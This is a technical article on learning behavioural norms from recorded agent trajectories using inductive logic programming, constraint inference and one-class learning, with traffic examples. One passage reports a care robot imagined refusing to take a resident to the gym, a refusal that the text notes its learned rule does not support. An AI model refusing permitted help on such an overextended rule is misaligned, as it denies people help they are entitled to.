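# Learning behavioural norms from agent trajectories with inductive logic programming and its probabilistic variants

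## Norms, trajectories and logic programs

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning that produces logical rules. An ILP system takes labelled examples, along with facts and definitions about the domain, and searches for rules that account for the labels. People can read and dispute these rules. Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and scientists have used ILP on problems such as drug design and yeast genetics. The examples can also come from recordings of behaviour. From a log of what drivers did at a set of junctions, an ILP system can produce a rule such as "going at a junction on red is forbidden". That rule may state a norm, which is a shared standard for which actions are forbidden, required or permitted in a given situation. It may also describe only a habit of those drivers, or result from a situation missing from the log.

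### Agents and trajectories

Work on learning from behaviour usually models an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, write an MDP as ⟨S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions. For each state and action, τ gives the probability of every next state, and μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward R(s, a) assigns a number to action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

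A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. An agent that follows a policy leaves behind a trajectory: the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on of states and the actions it took in them. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

In reinforcement learning, an agent searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. An outside observer seldom sees the rewards. For example, a camera at a junction records that a car stopped, but not how much the driver valued stopping.

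Rules also need a vocabulary for describing states. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on building norms into reinforcement learning agents, uses a labelled MDP, in which a function L maps each state to the properties that hold in it, such as "the light is red". Without the reward, the labelled MDP is ⟨S, A, P, L⟩, where P stands for the transition probabilities. This is close to what is available to someone learning norms from recordings.

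### Norms, habits, preferences and goals

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, defines norms as rules that determine which of the possible actions in a situation are permitted, required or prohibited. The word "possible" separates norms from physical constraints. A car can drive through a red light, which is a violation and may bring a sanction, but it can't drive through a concrete barrier. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, make sanctions part of the definition. They define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. NormGym is a simulated grid world in which a newcomer must work out a community's hidden norm. Agents can still make forbidden moves, and a red cross briefly marks any agent that does.

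A regularity is a pattern in what agents do that doesn't classify any behaviour as right or wrong. If every car in a recording is blue, a silver car is surprising but breaks no norm. Li and colleagues tested this distinction on eight norms that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly, by giving all the other agents in the simulation an extra habit that nobody punished. The model never identified the habit as the norm, but its score stayed perfect on only six of the eight.

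Norms are harder to distinguish from behaviour outside a simulation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, which reports the views of Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers behind NormGym, gives the example of a place where red means stop but many cars run the light. On this account, nobody knows how a community classifies an action under informal norms until they have watched many of its members interact. Behaviour is then the main evidence about the norm, though the two are still distinct.

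Preferences belong to what Sifakis calls a value system, which assigns utilities to outcomes. A traveller who takes the train because it costs less would break no rule by flying. Agents can also act on a preference that conflicts with a norm. A driver in a hurry may run a red light even though doing so is still prohibited. A goal is something the agent has to achieve or maintain, such as reaching an address. Achieving a goal implies very little about whether the agent followed the norms. Li and colleagues tested a route planner that had no knowledge of the norm on tasks they had designed so that the shortest path always broke it. The planner completed every task but broke the norm each time.

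Norms vary in form, and the simplest is a prohibition on single state-action pairs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, separate prohibitions, which hold at all times ("Don't empty the apple orchard"), from obligations to bring something about ("Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps"). Negation turns one into the other. For example, at a red light, where an agent can only go or wait, an obligation to wait is a prohibition on going. Deadlines are harder to handle, because a single state-action pair shows a missed payment only if the state includes a step count. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also describes constitutive norms, which define concepts such as "safety" within a normative system and do not regulate actions directly.

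### Why learn norms apart from rewards

A norm rules out some policies but usually leaves more than one. If a driver passes ten places where both going and stopping are allowed, 2¹⁰ (1,024) deterministic policies comply equally with the norm, and the reward is used to rank them. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025) models reinsurance this way, with norms and regulations defining a feasible region and the reward settling trade-offs inside it.

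A reward can encode a plain prohibition. Assigning −1 to each forbidden state-action pair and 0 to all others makes every compliant policy equally good and every violating policy worse. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no such reward exists for some other sets of acceptable policies. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction, as long as it always moves in the same one. A simpler example with two states shows why this is a problem. Suppose a driver passes two stretches of road, and the acceptable policies are "left on both" and "right on both". If both policies are optimal, then left and right are both optimal on each stretch. "Left, then right" is therefore optimal too, and no reward can exclude it.

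Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this limit applies to rewards that are Markov in the same state space. The limit disappears once the state records which side the driver chose first. A list of forbidden state-action pairs has the same limit, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer such lists to rewards.

The case for representing norms separately from reward is stronger when a norm conflicts with a goal. Designers usually handle such conflicts by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In NormGym, the newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a fixed penalty λ for each sanction, so an agent can still gain by violating a norm if the task reward is large enough. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only when the ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Outside degenerate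 cases, this excludes ranking policies first by compliance and then by task performance, as well as maximising task reward while keeping violations below a set level. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) showed that constrained MDPs, which require policies to meet thresholds on separate scores, can distinguish strictly more sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies than a single reward can.

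Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. If only the best compliant policy needs to rank first, a large enough penalty for violations is sufficient in any finite MDP where compliance is possible. The practical argument for separating norms from rewards therefore rests more on reuse, since a prohibition stays the same across tasks while the penalty needed to enforce it changes. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) learns constraints that several tasks share. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) argues that a simple reward plus hard constraints is often a shorter description of expert behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert and colleagues, 2023) learns such constraints as a logic program and gives it to a reinforcement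 learning agent before training, to speed up training and prevent violations during exploration.

NormGym offers some evidence that learning a norm and acting on it are separate difficulties. GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation in 44.0% of tests when it had to infer the norm, and in 90.7% when it was given the norm in words. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3% when it had to infer the norm.

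The drawback of separating rewards from constraints, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) acknowledges, is that many combinations of the two generate the same trajectories. A driver who never crosses a certain bridge may be obeying a ban or avoiding a toll. The method in that paper takes the reward as known, as do those of Chou and colleagues and of Scobee and Sastry, so the accuracy of the constraints they learn depends on the accuracy of the assumed reward.

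### Facts, rules and entailment

The notation of ILP comes from logic programming, and Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, give the standard definitions. A constant names one particular thing and begins with a small letter, as in `s4`. A variable stands for anything and begins with a capital, as in `X`. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of particular things. A predicate together with its arguments is an atom, such as `red(X)`, and an atom that a program asserts about particular things, such as `red(s4)`, is a fact. Rules have the form

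`head :- body1, body2, ..., bodyn.`

where ":-" reads as "if" and each comma as "and". The rule `forbidden(X) :- red(X), goes(X).` thus means that any X is forbidden if the light in X is red and the driver in X goes.

In logic, such a rule is a clause, a set of atoms and negated atoms joined by "or", such as "X is forbidden, or the light is not red, or the driver does not go". A Horn clause has at most one atom that is not negated. Rules with exactly one head are definite Horn clauses, and so are facts, which are rules with an empty body. Horn clauses cannot express a conclusion like "a or b is forbidden", but this restriction allows efficient inference.

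Predicates may also relate several things. Under the rule `forbidden(X) :- goes(X), on_right(Y, X).`, a vehicle X is forbidden to go if some vehicle Y is on its right. Most other learning methods use tables with one column per property, in which such a condition is awkward to express.

A set of clauses entails an atom, written ⊨, when the atom is true in every interpretation that makes all the clauses true. For definite clauses, entailment can be shown by chaining rules. If `red(s4)` and `goes(s4)` are facts or follow from other rules, then substituting `s4` for `X` gives `forbidden(s4)`. ILP usually adds the closed world assumption, which treats anything the program does not entail as false, so the colours a light is not showing don't have to be listed.

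### The learning task

An ILP problem has three inputs: background knowledge B, which holds the facts and definitions, a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative ones. A candidate set of rules is a hypothesis. The task is to find a hypothesis H such that

- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺ (H is complete), and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻ (H is consistent).

Without restrictions there are infinitely many hypotheses, so the user also sets a language bias, which fixes, for instance, how many variables a rule may have and which predicates it may use. Real data contain errors, so most systems accept hypotheses that cover many positive examples and few negative ones. By default, the ILP system Aleph scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones.

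An example is positive if the target predicate is true of it, and the term does not imply approval. The behaviour of norm-following agents provides positive examples when the target is `permitted` and negative examples when the target is `forbidden`. Examples of forbidden behaviour have to come from elsewhere, such as sanctions or a comparison with an agent that does not know the norms.

Negative examples can rule out a false norm quickly. In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol held the false hypothesis that agents must not move within distance 6 of a member of another group. It kept this hypothesis for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself. For an ILP learner that counts unpunished moves as permitted, the first of those 173 moves would have made the hypothesis inconsistent. Counting unpunished moves as permitted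 is sound in NormGym because every violation there draws a sanction, but on a real road an unpunished move may be a violation that went unnoticed.

### Six moments in traffic

Six state-action pairs from road traffic make the definitions concrete.

| Pair | Place | Light | Action | Also recorded | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | at junction | red | waits | | permitted |
| s2 | at junction | green | goes | | permitted |
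| s3 | away from junction | red | goes | | permitted |
| s4 | at junction | red | goes | blue car | forbidden |
| s5 | at junction | red | goes | raining | forbidden |
| s6 | at junction | red | goes | police wave the car on | permitted |

The background knowledge B contains one fact per recorded property: `at_junction(s1)`, `red(s1)`, `waits(s1)` and so on. For s3 there is no `at_junction` fact, so the closed world assumption places it away from the junction. Take the first five pairs, with `forbidden` as the target. E⁺ contains `forbidden(s4)` and `forbidden(s5)`, and E⁻ contains `forbidden(s1)`, `forbidden(s2)` and `forbidden(s3)`. One rule solves the problem:

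`forbidden(X) :- at_junction(X), red(X), goes(X).`

Both s4 and s5 meet all three conditions, and each permitted pair fails exactly one, so every condition is necessary. Without `at_junction(X)`, the rule would forbid s3, in which a car drives along a road while a light somewhere ahead is red. Without `red(X)`, it would forbid s2, and without `goes(X)`, it would forbid s1, in which the driver stops and waits. An extra condition can make the rule too narrow. With `blue_car(X)` added, the rule no longer entails `forbidden(s5)` and is incomplete.

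If the target were `permitted`, the same data would need three rules, one for waiting, one for a green light and one for being away from the junction. The third cannot be written with this vocabulary, because the only facts about s3 are that the light is red and the car goes, and both are also true of s4. The user would have to supply a predicate for "away from the junction".

Completeness and consistency do not always determine a single hypothesis. The two rules `forbidden(X) :- blue_car(X).` and `forbidden(X) :- raining(X).` also entail both forbidden pairs and none of the permitted ones, although no traffic code contains them. Preferring fewer rules selects the sensible hypothesis, but preferring fewer atoms does not, since each hypothesis has four. A language bias without car colour and weather would exclude the rival, but choosing it requires knowing in advance that neither matters.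 Adding an example of a silver car that runs a red light on a dry day, labelled "forbidden", would also rule out the rival by making it incomplete.

The sensible rule misclassifies s6, because a car that the police wave through a red light meets all three conditions. Adding more conditions of the same kind cannot fix this, because any single rule that covers both s4 and s5 can use only conditions that both meet, and s6 meets all of those too. The blue-car-and-rain hypothesis, although absurd, classifies s6 correctly. The natural fix is to add the exception "unless the police wave the car on", but definite clauses cannot express it, so s6 stays out of the data until rules can include exceptions.

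## From recorded behaviour to labelled examples

A real recording holds numbers such as positions, speeds and signal codes, without the facts and labels that came with the six traffic moments. Before an ILP system can start, someone has to turn these numbers into facts and decide which state-action pairs count as forbidden. Both steps affect which norms the system can find.

### Turning states into facts

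A map from states to facts takes a state-action pair and returns the facts that are true of it. Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, wrote such maps by hand for simulated road junctions. Each car has a position on a grid and can move in one of four directions or stand still. Suppose a car is at (3, 5), just west of a junction, the signal has code 1, and the car moves one cell east. The map turns these numbers into four facts:

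`onRoad(west). beforeJunction(west). tls1. go(east).`

The fact `tls1` means that the signals show red to east–west traffic. The norm is that `beforeJunction(west)`, `go(east)` and `tls1` must not hold together. Without the map, a learner would have to list every forbidden combination of coordinates, and the list would not work at another junction. Baert reused learned rules unchanged on a larger road layout by redefining the predicates for the new coordinates.

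On a real road the map also needs thresholds. If `at_junction` means "within 5 metres of the stop line", a car 5.1 metres away is not at the junction. A car that creeps forward at walking pace may count as going or as waiting, depending on the speed threshold the designer chooses.

A learner cannot find a norm if the map omits a predicate on which the norm depends. If the map omits the colour of the light from pairs s1 to s5, the permitted pair s2 has only the facts `at_junction` and `goes`, and the forbidden pair s4 has those facts plus `blue_car`. Any rule that covers s4 without mentioning `blue_car` also covers s2. Every complete and consistent hypothesis must therefore use `blue_car` to cover s4 and, by the same argument, `raining` to cover s5. If the map also omits `blue_car` and `raining`, no hypothesis fits, because s2 and s4 have identical facts and every rule covers both or neither.

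### Language models as suppliers of predicates

Choosing predicates takes expertise, and since 2025 several groups have tried using language models for part of this work. Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, start from written descriptions. One model proposes a list of predicates, another criticises it for up to five rounds, and a third translates each description into facts. An ILP solver then searches for the rules that minimise the sum of program size and classification errors.

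Yang and colleagues tested this on two artificial tasks after flipping 10% of the training labels. In the first, the system had to learn which shoes suit a business occasion, and it was right about 88% of the time with each of four language models. In the second, called Zendo, the rules concern relations between coloured pieces, such as a blue piece touching a red one, and accuracy was 77% to 81%. A rival method, in which the language model writes and corrects the rules itself, did better on shoes (95% to 98% with three of the models) but reached only 47% to 60% on Zendo. The ILP solver therefore helped most on the task with relational rules. Yang and colleagues generated the descriptions from templates that name the relevant attributes, so the models could extract many of the predicates directly from the text.

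In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested predicates that are not named in the data. They used the ILP system Aleph to learn nine types of poker hand, which they disguised as trains so that the language models could not recall the rules of poker. When cards could appear in any order, Aleph on its own learned none of the nine. A pair, for example, requires two different cards of the same rank, and Aleph could not express that two cards are different. A language model can supply a predicate such as `has_duplicate_rank`, which includes this condition.

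With predicates from language models, Aleph found the correct rule in 58% of trials, averaged over seven models. Yu and colleagues then used the logic programming language Prolog to run each proposed predicate on some of the examples, and returned the results to the model so it could revise its proposal. This raised the success rate to 80%, compared with 73% when the models criticised their own proposals. The rate fell to 67% without reuse of predicates invented for earlier hands.

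A predicate can have a suitable name but an unsuitable definition. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) studies game-playing agents whose rules use predicates such as "left of the ladder". In the Atari game Kangaroo, this has to mean "left of the ladder and on the same platform". In a simplified version of the game, agents scored 3,683 with definitions written by experts, 910 with unchanged definitions from the model Claude 4 Sonnet, and 3,625 when training adjusted those definitions to increase the reward.

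Adjusting predicates in this way is risky when they will be used to state norms. In some runs, the learned meaning of "on the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, which Shindo and colleagues attribute to the high reward for reaching it. Such a predicate partly describes what is rewarded, and a norm stated with it would have the same bias. The method also needs an initial list of predicates, as does *ALBI* (2026), in which a language model writes candidate rules and Prolog tests them. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) names predicates that an ILP system has invented, to make them easier to read.

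None of these experiments involved learning norms. For traffic, a language model would probably suggest a predicate for red lights immediately, because its training text includes traffic codes. This is useful if the recorded drivers follow a familiar code, but less useful for a community with unusual norms. The experiment with disguised poker hands tests that case more closely than the others do.

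### The missing forbidden examples

If the map is good and every driver in the recording obeys the norms, all the recorded pairs are permitted, and the learning task has a trivial solution whichever predicate is the target. If the target is `forbidden`, there are no positive examples, so a hypothesis with no rules is complete and consistent. If the target is `permitted`, there are no negative examples, so the single rule `permitted(X).`, which permits everything, is too. Baert points out that violations are rare in real recordings and can be dangerous to stage.

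The simplest remedy is to treat every unseen pair as forbidden. This extends the closed world assumption, which Cropper and Dumančić credit to Reiter (1977), from facts to behaviour. It works only if the recording contains everything that is permitted. For example, two places (at or away from a junction), two colours and two actions give eight possible pairs, so a log that contains only s1, s2 and s3 leaves five unseen. Going at a junction on red is forbidden, but the other four, such as waiting at a green light, are permitted and would be labelled wrongly.

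The assumption can be reasonable with enough data. To test learned rules, Baert first checked that 10,000 simulated trajectories included every correct action at every position on the road, then counted a pair as valid only if it occurred in at least one of them. Such a check is rarely possible with real recordings. Some differentiable methods instead generate artificial forbidden examples with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input.

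### Labels from a teacher

A person can also supply the labels. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, describe a care-home robot that consults a human teacher about new situations. In one, a resident asks the robot to take insulin from another resident. The teacher labels six cases. Taking the insulin is acceptable in the three where the robot has a record that the owner is not diabetic, and unethical in the three where it has no such record. XHAIL, an ILP system whose rules can contain "not", learns this rule:

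`unethical(takeInsulinFrom, V1, V2) :- person(V1), time(V2), not notdiabetic(V1, V2).`

Here "not" means "cannot be shown". Taking insulin from person V1 at time V2 is unethical unless the robot can show that V1 is not diabetic at that time. The rule is cautious, since missing information counts against the action.

In the second situation, residents want to leave their rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic. From six more labelled cases, XHAIL learns that going out is unethical for a resident who is positive. Dyoub and colleagues then imagine the robot refusing to take a woman to the gym because she tested positive two days earlier. The learned rule does not support this refusal by itself, because it requires a positive result at the time the resident goes out. In the training cases, one resident is positive at time 2 and may go out at time 3. The robot would need another rule for how long a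 positive result remains valid.

Using teacher labels avoids guessing from the absence of a behaviour, but it relies on the teacher knowing the norm and applying it consistently. If the teacher does not, the learned rule reflects only one person's judgement. Labels also take a lot of work to produce, and Dyoub and colleagues call the scarcity of examples a major challenge. They illustrate the method with these two situations and do not measure its accuracy on new cases.

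### Learning from permitted examples alone

One-class learning describes the region where permitted examples lie and treats everything outside it as forbidden. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, build this region from boxes. For each numerical feature, their algorithm estimates the density of the experts' values and cuts the feature into intervals around the density's peaks. It splits the data on the feature that gives the cleanest division, then repeats this inside each interval.

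In their illustration, experts travel from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9) around a prohibited area. The tree finds two boxes:

- x from 0.1 to 0.7, with y from 0.1 to 0.3
- x from 0.7 to 0.9, with y from 0.1 to 0.9

Everything outside the expert demonstrations becomes forbidden, including places that the experts had no reason to visit. Baert and colleagues therefore train an agent to earn reward, then remove the prohibitions that the agent seldom violates. The only remaining prohibition forbids x between 0.1 and 0.7 with y above 0.3. This pruning introduces an assumption about rewards, because it keeps a prohibition only if breaking it would increase the agent's reward.

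Baert and colleagues argue that behaviour inside the region is safe because the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They state that a union of boxes is always convex, which is false. In their example, the region contains (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The argument therefore does not guarantee safety, although the method may still work in practice.

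Their experiments on simulated robots show how a task can shape the learned constraints. The robots had to avoid hazards while either reaching a goal or pushing a box. On the goal task, a robot earned an average reward of 13.9 with constraints learned from that task, but 0.5 with constraints learned from the pushing task, because the latter were too strict. Using the goal task's constraints for pushing raised the hazard penalty from 26.2 to 54.5. If the trees had captured only the need to avoid hazards, the source task should have mattered much less. Poor demonstrations may explain part of the difference, since even the experts were bad at pushing the box.

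### Constraint inference

Constraint inference starts from what an agent would do if it pursued the goal without knowing the norms. If this nominal policy often takes an action that the experts never take, a prohibition may explain the difference. Scobee and Sastry turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that the reward is known and that agents choose better trajectories more often, but not always. The probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

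P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′. This is the maximum entropy model. According to *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), it matches the experts' average behaviour while being as random as possible otherwise.

A set of constraints C makes some trajectories unavailable. Let Z(C) be the same sum over the trajectories that remain. For a set D of N independent demonstrations, none of which violates C, the likelihood is

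P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ.

If any demonstration violates C, the likelihood is 0. The rewards in the numerator are fixed, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by making Z(C) smaller. Let p be the probability that an agent unaware of the norms would produce one of the excluded trajectories. Then Z(C) = (1 − p)Z, and

P(D | C) = P(D | no constraints) / (1 − p)ᴺ.

Scobee and Sastry consider all constraint sets equally plausible beforehand, so the most probable constraint is the one with the highest likelihood. This constraint excludes as much of the nominal policy's behaviour as possible without excluding any demonstration.

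Baert scores each state-action pair by multiplying how often the nominal policy visits the state by the probability of the action there. Baert then forbids the unseen pair with the highest score, gives it to an ILP system as a forbidden example, and repeats the process.

A red light provides a small example. Suppose running the light is worth −2 to a driver and waiting is worth −3, because it takes longer. A driver who does not know the norm runs the light with probability

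e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.050) ≈ 0.73

and waits with probability 0.27. If ten experts all wait, the likelihood without a constraint is 0.27¹⁰, or about 2 in a million. Once running the light is forbidden, waiting is the only option left, and the likelihood rises to 1. The prohibition makes the recording about 500,000 times more likely.

The calculation assumes perfect compliance. If one driver in a thousand runs the light, the likelihood of the true prohibition falls to 0. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limit, and they also acknowledge that their formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

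An inferred constraint may be a physical limit rather than a norm. Scobee and Sastry's definition covers behaviour that is prohibited, such as exceeding a speed limit, and behaviour that is impossible, such as accelerating faster than the engine allows. In their test with 16 volunteers, the constraint was an obstacle on the floor. Someone who wants to learn norms has to include physical limits in the nominal model first, or those limits will appear among the prohibitions.

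### False prohibitions from too little data

Forbidding an unseen action divides the likelihood by (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most 1, so the likelihood never falls. With no limit on the number of constraints, the best solution is to forbid every pair missing from the recording, which gives the same labels as the closed world assumption.

Scobee and Sastry suggest several ways to avoid this, including considering only a library of plausible constraints and subtracting a penalty for each constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the total penalty as a weight α times the number of constraints in the set. Trying every combination takes a lot of computation, so Scobee and Sastry use a greedy procedure that adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that excludes the most remaining probability. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020)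 also starts from this procedure. Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen this way exclude at least 75% as much probability as the best two, and that the figure is at least 63% for any number of constraints.

The procedure stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. Scobee and Sastry measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. A constraint that excludes behaviour with total probability p reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p). In their main examples they accept a constraint if the reduction exceeds 0.1, so p must be above about 0.095.

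This threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so the procedure is more likely to forbid legal behaviour when there are few of them. Suppose one driver in ten takes a legal shortcut, and the nominal policy predicts this correctly. Forbidding the shortcut reduces the divergence by −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105, so if no other constraint comes first, the procedure forbids it whenever no recorded driver takes it. The chance of this is 0.9³, or 73%, with three recorded drivers, and about 0.5% with 50.

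Scobee and Sastry's experiments show the same pattern. On a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the share of false constraints rose with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the recorded behaviour closely even though many of its constraints were false. In the test with volunteers, the method found the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that did not exist.

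In Baert's traffic example, the light happens to be green whenever a recorded car arrives, so no recorded car is in front of a red light. The system could then learn that being in front of a red light is forbidden, even for a car that waits. More data would help only if it included cars at red lights.

The method can also miss real prohibitions. On the grid, moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, but the method did not infer this constraint. The goal was to the right, so agents had almost no reason to make that move anyway, and its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

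### False prohibitions from a wrong reward

Even a large recording can produce a false prohibition if the assumed reward is wrong. In the earlier example, drivers may avoid a bridge because of a ban or a toll. Suppose the alternative is a longer road, and the assumed reward includes only travel time. The bridge then gets −2 and the longer road −3, the same numbers as for the red light. If ten drivers all take the longer road to avoid a toll, the method infers a ban on the bridge, and the ban again appears to make the recording 500,000 times more likely.

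Now suppose the bridge has a toll that is worth −6 to drivers, which makes its true value −8. A driver who is free to use the bridge does so with probability

e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.007.

The chance that all ten drivers would avoid it without a ban is about 94%, so no ban is needed to explain their behaviour. If the assumed reward is wrong, data from more drivers would only make the false ban look more certain.

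According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods usually look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data under the assumed reward. This gives a definite answer, but it can still be wrong, as it is for the bridge.

Recordings from before the constraint existed can help estimate the reward. For the test with volunteers, Scobee and Sastry estimated it from people who crossed the same floor without the obstacle. For a traffic norm, this would require recordings of similar drivers from before the norm came into force. Baert instead assigns a reward of 1 for reaching a place where a recorded trajectory ended and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to supply a reward, but the model leaves out every other reason for choosing a route, so a toll that drivers avoid can still look like a ban.

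## Golem and Metagol: generalising examples and filling in rule templates

Given facts and labels, an ILP system must generalise from a few cases to a rule. Golem, which Stephen Muggleton and Cao Feng published in 1990, compares positive examples and keeps what they have in common. Metagol, a system from the 2010s, fills in rule templates that the user supplies. Both can learn the red-light norm from the five traffic pairs s1 to s5, but either can also return a different rule that fits the same pairs.

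### The least general generalisation

Golem's method comes from Gordon Plotkin, who defined in 1971 when one clause is more general than another. Clause C subsumes clause D if some substitution for the variables in C turns it into D or a part of D. For example, `forbidden(X) :- red(X).` subsumes `forbidden(s4) :- red(s4), goes(s4).`, with `s4` in place of `X`. The least general generalisation (lgg) of two clauses is the most specific clause that subsumes both, so any other clause that subsumes both also subsumes the lgg.

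*Learning Horn Clauses using the ILP System GOLEM* (Nicoletti and Monard) describes how to calculate the lgg. The calculation keeps identical constants and replaces different constants with a variable, using the same variable whenever the same pair of constants recurs, so the lgg of `p(a, a)` and `p(b, b)` is `p(X, X)`. Two atoms have an lgg only if they share a predicate. For two rules, the calculation takes the lgg of the heads, then pairs every condition of one rule with every condition of the other and keeps each lgg that exists.

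An example such as `forbidden(s4)` has no conditions to compare. Golem therefore uses the lgg relative to background knowledge, which first turns each example into a rule with all the background facts as its conditions:

`forbidden(s4) :- (all facts in B).`
`forbidden(s5) :- (all facts in B).`

For s1 to s5, B contains 16 facts. The heads combine into `forbidden(X)`, where `X` replaces `s4` in one rule and `s5` in the other. The facts `at_junction(s4)` and `at_junction(s5)` likewise combine into `at_junction(X)`, and the facts about `red` and `goes` combine into `red(X)` and `goes(X)`. The combined rule doesn't mention the blue car because B has no fact `blue_car(s5)` to combine with `blue_car(s4)`, and it doesn't mention rain because B has no fact `raining(s4)`.

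The full result has 52 conditions, because the calculation also combines facts about unrelated moments. For instance, `red(s1)` and `red(s3)` give `red(Y)`, which only requires that the light was red at some moment. The 49 conditions that do not mention `X` are all true whatever `X` is, so Golem can discard them. This leaves the norm:

`forbidden(X) :- at_junction(X), red(X), goes(X).`

### Deleting conditions that no permitted example needs

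Suppose it rained during s4 as well as s5. B then contains `raining(s4)`, so `raining(X)` becomes a fourth condition, and the rule no longer forbids running a red light when it isn't raining. Golem next deletes conditions, as long as the rule still covers no negative example. Without `raining(X)`, the rule still excludes the permitted pairs s1, s2 and s3, so Golem deletes that condition. It keeps the other three because each is then the only condition that excludes a particular permitted pair.

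This works only if Golem deletes `raining(X)` before the other conditions. The three permitted pairs happened in dry weather, so `raining(X)` excludes all of them by itself. If Golem deletes the others first, it ends with `forbidden(X) :- raining(X).`, which forbids doing anything in the rain. If it had also rained during s1, s2 and s3, `raining(X)` would exclude nothing, and Golem would delete it in any order. A log for learning norms therefore needs to include permitted behaviour recorded in the same conditions as the violations.

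In Nicoletti and Monard's experiment with animals, one generalisation of three mammals included the conditions that the animal gives milk, is warm-blooded and has no gills. This step removed every condition except giving milk, which was enough to exclude all the negative examples. Without negative examples, the step removes every condition. In their example of this, a description of two pictures shrinks to `scene(X)`, which is true of anything. If the target is `forbidden`, a log without permitted examples would produce a rule that forbids everything.

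When there are many examples, Golem by default picks eight random pairs of positive ones, computes the relative lgg of each pair, and keeps the lgg that covers the most positive examples without covering a negative one. It then generalises this rule with further examples for as long as the coverage increases. Finally, it shortens the rule, removes the examples that the rule covers, and starts again. The animal data contained only one fish and one amphibian, and Golem found no good rule for either, so it left them as separate facts. The same would happen to a norm with a single recorded violation, since Golem needs two examples to generalise.

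### The determinacy restriction

Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, says a relative lgg can contain up to (n + 1)ᵐ atoms for n background facts and m examples. With the 16 traffic facts, the maximum is 289 atoms for two violations and about two trillion for ten.

In the traffic example, Golem can easily discard most of the atoms because they do not involve `X`. Predicates that relate several things are harder to handle. Suppose `near(X, Y)` links each driver to every vehicle nearby, and each violation involves three such vehicles. The calculation pairs each of the three vehicles in s4 with each of the three in s5, which gives nine conditions of the form `near(X, Y)`, each with a different variable in place of `Y`. Ten violations give 3¹⁰ (59,049) such conditions. They all involve `X`, so Golem cannot discard them as unrelated.

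The determinacy restriction prevents this by allowing each new variable only one possible value once the earlier variables in the rule have values. The predicate `directly_ahead(X, Y)` satisfies the restriction because only one vehicle can be directly ahead, and it adds one condition however many examples there are. Two parameters, i and j, also limit how many steps a new variable may be from the head of the rule and how many variables an atom may contain. Both are 2 by default.

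The restriction rules out some natural ways of stating norms about other agents. The rule that a vehicle must give way to any vehicle on its right uses `on_right(Y, X)`, which breaks the restriction when two vehicles are on the right. In this case the user can instead define "the nearest vehicle on the right", which is unique and exists whenever any vehicle is on the right.

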